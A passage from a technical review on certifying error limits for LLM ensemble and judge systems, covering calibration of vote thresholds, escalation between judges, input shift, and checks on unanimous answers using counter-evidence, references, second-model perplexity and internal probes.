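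The failure probability δ applies separately to each recalibration. If the operator sets a new rule each month from a new, independent sample with δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve rules exceeds the error limit could be as high as 46%.

### A limit below the error floor

A calibration procedure can only choose among the acceptance rules that the score allows. When the score is a vote count, the strictest rule accepts every unanimous input, so no rule can meet a limit below the error floor, *u*/*c*. With such a limit, more labels only make the procedure more certain to fail.

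In the medical study, for example, 746 MedQA questions had a unanimous first vote. A random half of them, set aside for calibration, would contain 373 questions and an average of 50 errors, a rate of 13.4%. Because these questions all have the same vote count, a rule based on that count can only be tested on all 373 together.

| Limit | *p*-value of the unanimous set | Passes at δ = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
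| 10% | about 0.99 | No |
| 15% | about 0.2 | No |
| 20% | about 0.0006 | Yes |

The failures at 10% and 15% have different causes. The 10% limit is below the measured floor, so if that measurement is about right, labeling more questions would not help. The 15% limit is just above the floor, and the sample is too small to show that the true rate is below 15%. To pass at that limit, the sample of 373 questions could contain at most 44 errors. If the true rate is 13.4%, the operator would need roughly 1,400 unanimous questions for an even chance of passing.

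Wang and colleagues write that no vote-based score can certify any coverage within the unanimous set. That is correct for error limits of 10% and 15%, but at 20% the vote alone would be enough, because the whole unanimous set meets the limit.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found a similar floor with semantic entropy, which is zero when all of a model's sampled answers have the same meaning. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, many right answers and many wrong ones had scores at or near zero. For Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage.

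Phillips and colleagues set their thresholds by the naive method, keeping the loosest threshold whose measured error rate met the target. At strict targets, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target. They also tested adding a second score, from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. This lowered the minimum achievable error rate and brought the error rate closer to the target. The combination helped in most of their tests, but not reliably on the hardest set of medical questions, where the second score was harder to calibrate.

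### Certifying part of the unanimous set

To get below the floor, Wang and colleagues gave each unanimous answer a finer score, based on whether the samples' reasons support one another and whether the answer survives contrary evidence. They then applied Learn-then-Test separately to questions with a unanimous first vote and to those that reached agreement later. The system abstains on questions that never reached agreement.

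Each group has a grid of 20 thresholds, which accept from 5% to 100% of the group in steps of 5 percentage points. With δ = 0.05 and 40 tests in total, a threshold passes only if its *p*-value is at most 0.00125. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves and averaged the results.

They first tried two simpler approaches on all MedQA questions together. Naive calibration with a target of 10% gave an error rate of 15.7% on the test questions. This is an average over 50 splits, so the miss of nearly 6 points is probably too large to come only from thresholds that looked good by chance. It may mean that no threshold came close to 10%.

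The other approach, a single Learn-then-Test calibration for all the questions, found no passing threshold at any limit from 5% to 20%. Wang and colleagues explain that the groups are too different for one threshold to suit them all. That explanation seems incomplete at 20%, because accepting every question with a unanimous first vote is itself a single threshold, and by the calculation above it would usually pass. The single calibration may have used a different score.

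Calibrating the groups separately worked better. The table shows results for the unanimous set of MedQA with the finer score.

| Model and calibration data | Limit | Share of the unanimous set accepted | Error rate on accepted test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, half of the questions | 15% | 55.3% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, 875 unanimous questions | 15% | 89.2% | below the limit |
| Qwen3-8B, 875 unanimous questions | 10% | 21.9% | 6.5% |
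| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, half of the questions | 10% | 41.0% | below the limit |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, half of the questions | 15% | 99.7% | below the limit |

In the first row, the system answers 55.3% of the unanimous questions, which is about 32% of all MedQA questions. The error rate of 9.0% is far below the limit because the test is strict. At a 15% limit, a threshold that accepts 200 calibration questions can pass only with 15 or fewer errors, or 7.5%. The error rate on the test half did not exceed the limit in any of the 50 splits.

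An operator has only one calibration sample, though, and the coverage it yields can differ a good deal from the average. Wang and colleagues give the 55.3% average a standard error of 3.8 points over 50 splits, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points across individual splits. With 875 calibration questions the standard deviation is about 3 points, so the extra labels made coverage much more predictable as well as raising its average.

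The result at 10% contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim, in the same paper, that a group whose overall error rate exceeds the limit receives no certified region. Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time, but with 875 calibration questions the system could still answer 21.9% of them under a 10% limit. The claim is true of scores that are constant within the group, such as a vote count. But a score that ranks answers within the group can separate out a subset with a lower error rate. Whether that subset passes depends on how well the score ranks answers and on the sample size.

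#### Pooled domains and averaged specialties

No threshold passed at any limit when the calibration questions from MedQA and the medical part of MMLU-Pro were combined. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the different error rates of the two unanimous sets, 13.4% and 17.7%. The test is still valid despite this difference, provided the mixture of questions stays the same in use. But if equal scores correspond to different error rates in the two domains, a threshold strict enough for one may reject more questions than necessary in the other, or accept too many errors. Even if a threshold had passed on the pooled sample, its error bound would have applied only to that mixture.

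A similar problem arises within a single domain. At the 15% limit, 19.1% of the accepted answers to emergency medicine questions were wrong, compared with 4.0% for endocrinology. Both figures are consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the unanimous set as a whole. The 19.1% is uncertain because there were only 42 unanimous emergency questions. Still, a hospital that used the system mainly in its emergency department could not rely on the 15% bound and would need to calibrate separately on emergency questions.

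### Escalation from one judge to the next

A system that escalates to stronger models needs a threshold for each model. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to set these thresholds for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. Mistral-7B judges each case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. The system abstains if GPT-4's confidence is below its threshold too.

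Each judge's confidence comes from a small ensemble of its own runs. In the main experiments the judge answers five times, each time after seeing a different set of examples of human preferences, and the system averages the probabilities. If the runs favour different texts, the average is low.

Calibration goes through the three judges in order. Fixed-sequence testing sets the first judge's threshold on the whole calibration sample. The second judge's threshold then comes only from the calibration cases that the first judge passed on, because these are the cases it will receive in use, and they are likely to be harder. Each judge has a failure probability of δ/3, so the probability that any judge's error rate exceeds the limit is at most δ. If none does, the whole system's error rate is also within the limit, because it is an average of the judges' error rates, weighted by how many cases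 each one decides.

Jung and colleagues compared this with GPT-4 alone under a naive threshold, using δ = 0.1 and 1,000 random splits of each dataset. The TL;DR dataset contains summaries, and Chat Arena contains answers to real users.

| Dataset and required agreement with people | Method | Coverage | Splits that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | GPT-4, naive threshold | 57.7% | 47.5% |
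| TL;DR, 90% | Three judges, tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat Arena, 85% | GPT-4, naive threshold | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chat Arena, 85% | Three judges, tested thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The naive threshold missed the requirement about half the time, as expected for a rule with no margin for chance variation. Coverage was similar for both methods, but they used different judges as well as different calibration, so the comparison does not show how much the tests reduced coverage. On Chat Arena, GPT-4 decided only 17.5% of the cases that the three judges accepted.

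Weaker judges can also meet a requirement by abstaining more often. A panel of three models cheaper than GPT-4 reached the required 80% agreement with people on Chat Arena in 90.8% of splits, at 68.3% coverage and about an eighth of GPT-4's cost. GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of cases when it answered all of them.

These guarantees concern agreement with human labels, and each label in Chat Arena is one person's choice. For example, if people and models both prefer longer answers, a judgment that follows this preference counts as correct.

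### When the mix of inputs changes

All these bounds assume that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration sample. Suppose a certified rule is wrong on 9% of the answers it accepts, under a limit of 15%, and a new kind of question arrives on which it is wrong 30% of the time. The rule exceeds its limit once the new kind makes up more than 29% of accepted answers, although the votes and scores may look the same as before.

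Some differences between the calibration and test data do little harm. Jung and colleagues divided Chat Arena so that no model had answers in both the calibration sample and the test. The judges still met the requirement in more than 90% of splits at every level tested. At the 85% level, coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the original experiment. But this was a mild change, since users' questions and people's preferences came from the same source in both halves.

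Zhou and Lin tested a more drastic change with their fact-checking panel. Their method, which offers no formal guarantee, uses a calibration sample to label a panel as high-risk or not, and checks the claims a high-risk panel accepts against a reference. It labeled their panel as not high-risk on self-contradictory claims, and Zhou and Lin kept that label while replacing those claims with other kinds of false claim. The panel's majority accepted 43% of false claims, as reported earlier, when claims with altered numbers replaced all the self-contradictory ones. The table also gives the acceptance rates for partial replacement and for other kinds of false claim.

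| Share of false claims replaced | With altered numbers | With altered entities | With false scientific claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 21.7% | 6.3% | 11.3% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 11.1% | 19.8% |

Replacing a tenth of the false claims with ones that contained altered numbers quadrupled the rate of false acceptances. A certified threshold would be equally vulnerable to this change, because its proof also depends on the original mix of claims.

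Enough fresh labels can reveal such a change. After a complete switch to altered entities, Zhou and Lin relabeled the panel as high-risk in all ten of their splits based on a new audit of 95 false claims, in six splits with an audit of 50, and in three with an audit of 25.

Part of the difficulty is that their label depends on error correlation and false-consensus lift, which are hard to estimate from a few errors. Counting the false acceptances directly would detect the change more often. With 50 false claims, the panel would accept three or more about 3% of the time before the switch to altered entities and about 93% of the time after it. An operator with a certified rule can run the same kind of check by regularly repeating the audit of accepted answers and recalibrating when the errors exceed what the old bound allows.

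## Checking answers on which every member agrees

To get below the error floor, the operator has to put the unanimous answers through a further check and escalate those that fail.

A check on unanimous answers multiplies the ratio of wrong to right answers in the accepted set by *w*/*r*, where *w* is the share of wrong answers that pass the check and *r* is the share of right answers that pass. Adding a member to the ensemble changes the ratio in the same way. Suppose 5% of unanimous answers are wrong. A check that rejects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones has a factor of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, which lowers the error rate to 2.8%. A check that rejects half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones would leave the error rate at 5% and halve coverage.

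Many checks give each answer a score instead of marking it right or wrong. Studies usually summarise these scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. A score's AUROC on all answers can differ widely from its AUROC on unanimous answers, so a published figure is useful here only if it was measured on unanimous answers alone.

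### Searching for evidence against the answer

Wang and colleagues test each unanimous answer in their medical system by looking for reasons to doubt it. The check has four steps:

1. Show the model the question and the agreed answer, and ask for two to four search queries that might turn up evidence against it.
2. Retrieve up to eight documents with the system's ordinary search tool.
3. Ask all eight members the question again with these documents in the prompt. Tell them to re-examine the agreed answer, but to change it only if the evidence warrants it.
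4. Record the keep rate, which is the share of members that give the original answer again. The answer has flipped if it no longer has a majority.

One question was about a patient who developed pneumonia after a week in hospital following a stroke. All eight members answered *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the usual cause of pneumonia caught outside hospitals. The model then searched for information on pneumonia caught in hospital, and given the retrieved documents, all eight members switched to the right answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*.

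Most wrong unanimous answers do not flip. With Qwen3-8B, 14.0–26.5% of them flipped across three benchmarks, compared with 3.3–5.5% of right unanimous answers.

On MedQA, where 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong, the check flipped 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones. Escalating all of these to a reviewer would lower the error rate among the remaining answers only from 13.4% to 12.2%. Adopting the revised answers would add errors overall, because it would correct at most 14 and introduce about 27. A flip is therefore a reason to have the question reviewed, but not to change the answer automatically.

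Wang and colleagues also varied what the members received, to find out what causes the flips.

| What the members received | Wrong answers that flipped | Right answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and the instruction to re-examine | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Counter-evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Unrelated documents and the instruction to re-examine | 1.0% | 0.2% |
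| The instruction to re-examine, without documents | 0% | 0% |

Asking the members to think again changed none of the 746 majorities, so the documents' content must have caused nearly all the flips. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 100 wrong answers. The 95% intervals for the advantage of counter-evidence over the two versions without it run from about 2 or 3 percentage points to 17.

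The check may catch so few errors because it works better on overlooked details than on false information the model has learned. In the pneumonia example, the members had overlooked a detail in the question, and the documents drew attention to it. When the error comes from false information, the same model has to generate a query that retrieves contrary evidence and then recognise that the evidence contradicts its answer. Wang and colleagues did not compare these two kinds of error, so this is only a plausible explanation.

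Models also differ in how readily they abandon unanimous answers. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 54.2% of its wrong ones, but also up to 28.3% of its right ones. On those figures *w*/*r* is about 0.64, compared with 0.90 for Qwen3-8B on MedQA. The check would therefore lower Llama's error rate more, but it could also discard over a quarter of its right answers.

The keep rate separates right answers from wrong ones better than the flip verdict alone, because it also reflects a few members changing their answers. Its AUROC was between 0.638 and 0.729 in all seven combinations of model and benchmark. The check is slow. On MedQA, it added a median of 114 seconds per question to the 72 seconds the system spent answering.

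### Comparing the members' reasons

Members that agree on an answer may still give different reasons for it. Wang and colleagues expected the eight members to cite the same medical mechanism when their shared answer was right and to improvise different justifications when it was wrong. They extracted the concluding claim from each member's explanation and used a small model to estimate the probability that one claim implies another. For each pair of members, they estimated this probability in both directions and kept the lower value, then averaged over all 28 pairs.

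This score had an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, only a little better than chance. But it requires no new answers, and scoring a whole dataset takes minutes on one graphics processor. Averaging it with the keep rate, after putting both on the same scale, raised the AUROC to 0.685 on MedQA and 0.688 on MMLU-Pro. This average is the finer score that let the system certify part of the unanimous set.

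The pneumonia question is a counterexample to the idea behind the score. All eight members assumed that the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, so both their reasons and their answers agreed.

The extraction rule may weaken the score further. It searches for sentences near the end that contain words such as "therefore" or "option". In the paper's example, the extracted sentence is little more than a statement that option C is the most accurate description. Eight sentences of that kind would imply one another regardless of the reasoning that came before them.

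### Giving the members a trusted reference

The checks above rely on information the model already has or can find itself. Zhou and Lin instead gave their three fact-checking judges a trusted text to compare with each claim. This reduced the number of unanimously accepted claims from 34 to zero for those with altered numbers, and from 9 to zero for those with altered entities.

This was an easy test, because each false claim differed from its reference in a single detail. SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with published research, is harder because nobody wrote the references to match the claims. Before reading any references, the judges unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false claims. They unanimously accepted none after reading either the relevant abstract or just the sentences that the benchmark marks as evidence, although zero in 190 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about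 1.6%. The judges' errors remained correlated (0.247 when they read the marked sentences and 0.108 when they read full abstracts), so the references made unanimous errors rare but did not make the judges independent.

Using larger judges did not remove the need for references. A panel of three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false claims, twice as many as the small panel, and a majority of the three accepted 44. When Zhou and Lin had the panel recheck every accepted claim against a full abstract, the majority accepted only 2.

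#### References from a search engine

Most systems would have to find their own references. Zhou and Lin simulated this with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. They deliberately chose a weak method. For 70% of the false claims, the top-ranked sentence was not one of those marked as evidence.

The table shows how many of 190 true and 190 false claims the small panel accepted by majority vote. The counts are calculated from the paper's proportions.

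| Reference | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Error rate among accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 113 | 40 | 26% |
| One retrieved sentence | 56 | 3 | 5% |
| Three retrieved sentences | 62 | 4 | 6% |

When retrieval was poor, the panel accepted about half as many true claims. It also accepted fewer false claims, 3 with one retrieved sentence compared with 5 with the benchmark's own evidence. This is probably because the judges accept a claim only if the reference supports it, so an irrelevant sentence leads them to reject true and false claims alike. Measuring only false acceptances would therefore make bad references look better than good ones.

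References can also lead judges to accept false claims. Without a reference, the judges rejected nearly all of the 300 self-contradictory claims, but they accepted 42 when given one, perhaps because part of each claim matched the reference. Zhou and Lin's policy uses references only to overturn acceptances. A claim that the panel rejects without a reference stays rejected, so the check cannot add false acceptances.

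The extra model calls cost about a thousandth of a cent per claim, and nearly all the expense is in getting a trustworthy reference. Zhou and Lin estimate that checking accepted claims is worthwhile if a reference costs less than 16–42% of the harm from one false acceptance, depending on the kind of claim.

### Measuring a second model's surprise

When no reference is available, a model from outside the ensemble can read the answer. Gorbett and Jana's main measure, cross-model perplexity, is

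exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_T) / *T*),

where *T* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer and *p*ₜ is the probability that the second model gives to token *t*. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. Their geometric mean is 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. A high value means that the second model would have been unlikely to write this answer. The calculation takes one pass through the second model, which does not have to generate any text.

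Gorbett and Jana tested the measure on all of a model's answers, so its advantage over the model's own uncertainty on MMLU may not hold for unanimous answers. On one pair of models, average perplexity was about nine times as high when only the answering model was wrong as it was across the other three outcomes (both right, both wrong, or only the reader wrong). That case cannot occur among unanimous answers if the reader is a member of the ensemble, because the reader has given the same answer.

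Even a model outside the ensemble may make the same mistake. When Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance. Mistral-7B's own uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.847 on the same answers. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions and probably lacked much of the same knowledge.

The operator could instead have the outside model answer the question, which makes it a new member of the ensemble. In Gorbett and Jana's tests, comparing the two models' answers was barely better than perplexity on MMLU (0.756 against 0.749) but far better on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems (0.898 against 0.623). Using perplexity to save computation is therefore reasonable for multiple-choice questions but a poor choice for calculations. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was right scored only 0.518 on MMLU.

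### Reading the model's own signals

A language model computes the probability of every word it writes, so an operator who runs the model can get this signal without extra computation. In the medical study, the average log-probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.680 on the unanimous set of MedQA, compared with 0.642 for the keep rate, which takes nearly two minutes per question to obtain. All three scores together reached 0.730.

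Across all MedQA questions, the same log-probability scored only 0.400. This may be because members in later rounds see earlier answers and are asked to converge, which makes their wording more predictable while their answers are wrong more often. Questions with a unanimous first vote never reach those rounds.

#### Confident errors in financial questions

Output probabilities were less informative in a study of financial questions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) gave three models excerpts from company filings and asked for figures such as a percentage change. Each model answered once and then eight more times, and the study counted an answer as confident if all eight repeats matched it. On the FinQA benchmark, 15–23% of confident answers were wrong.

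Wang trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The probe uses activity from two thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the words of the answer. A second version uses the activity just before the model starts to answer. The table gives the AUROC on confident FinQA answers. "Best output signal" is the best of four scores based on word probabilities and the model's own true-or-false judgment of its answer.

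| Model | Best output signal | Classifier before the answer | Classifier on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The model's internal activity carries information that the output signals miss. But most of this information is available before the model starts its answer, so the classifier seems mainly to recognise questions that the model tends to get wrong, and only partly to detect errors in particular answers. Some of its success comes from superficial features of the text. In a pilot test on all answers, the same kind of classifier scored 0.625 on a network with random weights, so about 0.63 is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

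Of Qwen3-8B's confident answers, 23% were wrong. Among the most suspicious 5% of them, 79% were wrong, and reviewing those would catch 17% of the errors. Reviewing the most suspicious 30% would catch 60% of the errors, but roughly 13% of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong.

A classifier trained on FinQA worked poorly on TAT-QA, another set of financial questions, and one trained on TAT-QA worked poorly on FinQA. The AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually ending below that of the output signals. An operator therefore needs labelled answers for each new task. The operator also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely provide.

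Phillips and colleagues' classifier, which also reads the model before the model answers, has the same two requirements. It gives different scores to answers that all have a semantic entropy of zero. But its overall performance on TriviaQA was better than semantic entropy's for one model, equal for another and worse for two.

#### Evidence that some errors leave no trace

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Alignment Paradox*. They compared five base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common after the further training. When the researchers drew ten more samples for each question with such an error, the instruction-trained models kept repeating the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 for base models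 to 0.51 for instruction-trained ones.

Huang and colleagues also converted each layer's activity into the word the model would choose at that point. Confident right answers and confident wrong ones followed almost the same path, and both settled only in the last 15% of layers. They conclude that the internal states give no early warning of the wrong ones.

This seems to contradict Wang's results from two thirds of the way through the network, but the methods differ. Converting internal activity into words shows only which word scores highest at that point, whereas a trained classifier can use any pattern that correlates with errors, including signs that the question is hard. The questions differed too, since Huang and colleagues asked for single facts and Wang asked for calculations. Internal signals may be weaker for false facts than for faulty arithmetic.

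Huang and colleagues tested five defences that require no retraining, including prompt warnings, self-correction and an entropy threshold. None removed more than 8.3% of confident errors, and the three that kept at least 97% of right answers removed 4.8–8.3%. By comparison, rejecting the most suspicious 5% of Qwen3-8B's confident FinQA answers would remove 17% of the errors and keep almost 99% of the right answers. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that labelled training data helps.

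### Dividing a review budget

An operator who can review only some inputs must divide the reviews between split and unanimous votes. Krishnamaneni calculates how to divide them for the nine-member version of the two-state model, in which 10% of questions come with flawed evidence and members err on 20% of the others. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time checks the selected questions, and its answers replace the majority's.

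The best division depends on how strongly the flawed evidence misleads members. The table shows the model's results for error rates of 80% and 90% on the affected questions.

| Vote | 80%: share of questions | 80%: majority wrong | 90%: share of questions | 90%: majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 8.3% | 26.0% | 7.5% | 20.8% |
| 6 to 3 | 17.9% | 11.2% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| 7 to 2 | 30.2% | 10.1% | 28.9% | 6.0% |
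| 8 to 1 | 30.2% | 10.0% | 31.1% | 12.5% |
| 9 to 0 | 13.4% | 10.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

At 80%, the majority is wrong most often on the closest votes, so checking should start with those. At 90%, it is wrong most often on unanimous votes, so checking should start there, move next to the 5–4 votes, and end with the 6–3 votes, even though these are nearly as close as the 5–4 votes.

Krishnamaneni compares three ways of spending the same number of checks, which is enough to cover all the 5–4 and 6–3 votes.

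| Members' error rate on flawed evidence | Questions checked | Error with no checks | Closest votes first | Random checks | Largest expected gain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.15% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24.06% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

At 90%, always sending the closest votes to the verifier is worse than choosing at random. Checking the unanimous votes first and then the 5–4 votes removes nearly three times as many errors as checking the closest votes.

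The rule behind the last column is to rank the vote levels by

expected gain = majority's error rate − verifier's error rate,

and to work down the list until the budget runs out or the gain reaches zero. If some checks cost more than others, the natural extension is to rank by gain per unit of cost.

If the verifier is equally reliable on all inputs, it should check unanimous votes as a group before split votes only if the unanimous votes are wrong more often. They were not wrong more often on any of Liu's seven benchmarks, so for an ensemble like his, the verifier should check split votes first.

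#### When the verifier shares the mistake

The rule uses the verifier's error rate at a given vote level, which may be much higher than its average rate. Suppose members err on 90% of the questions with flawed evidence, and this evidence misleads the verifier half the time. By the same formulas, checking a unanimous vote then lowers the chance of error by about 11 percentage points instead of 22. Checking a 5–4 vote still lowers it by 18, so the close votes should again be checked first.

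If the evidence always misleads the verifier, the verifier is wrong on 25.8% of unanimous votes and the majority on 24.3%, so checking these votes adds errors. This could happen to a reviewer who reads the same flawed document as the members. Krishnamaneni recommends recording where each member's evidence came from, which would also help reviewers look for evidence elsewhere.

#### Choosing among unanimous answers

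An operator can prioritize some unanimous answers for review over others. The earlier ensemble splits on 200 questions, with 60 errors, and agrees on 800, with 40 errors. A perfect reviewer with time for 238 questions should begin with the 200 split votes. Reviewing another 38 unanimous answers at random would find about 2 errors. If counter-evidence flips answers at the same rates as on MedQA, it would flag about 38 of the 800, and reviewing those would find 5 or 6 errors. That is fewer than four more errors than random selection would find, and the check would take about 25 hours of computation at 114 seconds per question.

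A score that takes almost no compute can be applied to every answer, whether or not the members agree. Wang tested this on FinQA with enough reviewers to check 20% of all answers. For Qwen3-8B, ranking answers by the internal classifier caught 45% of all errors and 40% of the confident errors, compared with 38% and 25% when ranking by a combination of output signals. For Llama-3.1-8B, both rankings caught 38% of all errors, but the classifier caught 26% of the confident errors and the output signals only 11%.

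#### Errors with different costs

The gain also depends on which errors matter most. Zhou and Lin compared two ways of choosing which claims to check, either those on which their judges disagreed or those that the majority accepted. Each test had 150 true and 150 false claims, and the counts below are calculated from their averages.

| Altered detail in false claims | Claims checked against references | Number checked | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
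|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Those that split the judges | 140 | 30 | 36 |
| Number | Those the majority accepted | 151 | 0 | 63 |
| Entity | Those that split the judges | 102 | 5 | 24 |
| Entity | Those the majority accepted | 114 | 0 | 54 |

Checking accepted claims eliminated false acceptances, including the unanimous ones, but left many true claims rejected. With altered numbers, both policies produced about the same total number of mistakes (66 and 63). With altered entities, checking accepted claims produced almost twice as many mistakes in total (54 against 29), so it is worthwhile there only if accepting a false claim does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

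#### What the operator has to measure

To apply the rule, the operator needs four quantities for each vote level: its share of inputs, the majority's error rate, the verifier's error rate on the same inputs, and the cost of a check. The log gives each level's share of inputs. Estimating the two error rates requires a random sample of inputs from every level, labelled by a source other than the verifier. Krishnamaneni suggests testing on separate data whether the resulting division catches more errors, since the estimated rates may be too imprecise to rank the levels correctly.

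Part of the budget should still go to auditing a random sample of the unanimous answers that pass a check. The operator needs this audit to estimate *w* and to notice if it rises.
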